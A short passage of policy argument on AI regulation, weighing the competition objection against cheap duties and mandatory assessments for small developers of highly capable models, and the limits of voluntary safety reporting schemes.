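The competition argument is a good reason not to impose expensive duties on every developer, but it is a weak objection to cheap ones. It is also a weak objection to requiring a full assessment from the few small companies that train highly capable models, because they spend far more on computing than testing would cost. A voluntary scheme would let careful suppliers show that they are careful, but careless ones could decline to take part. Customers could reasonably treat a missing report as a warning only if nearly every careful supplier could afford to get a report.
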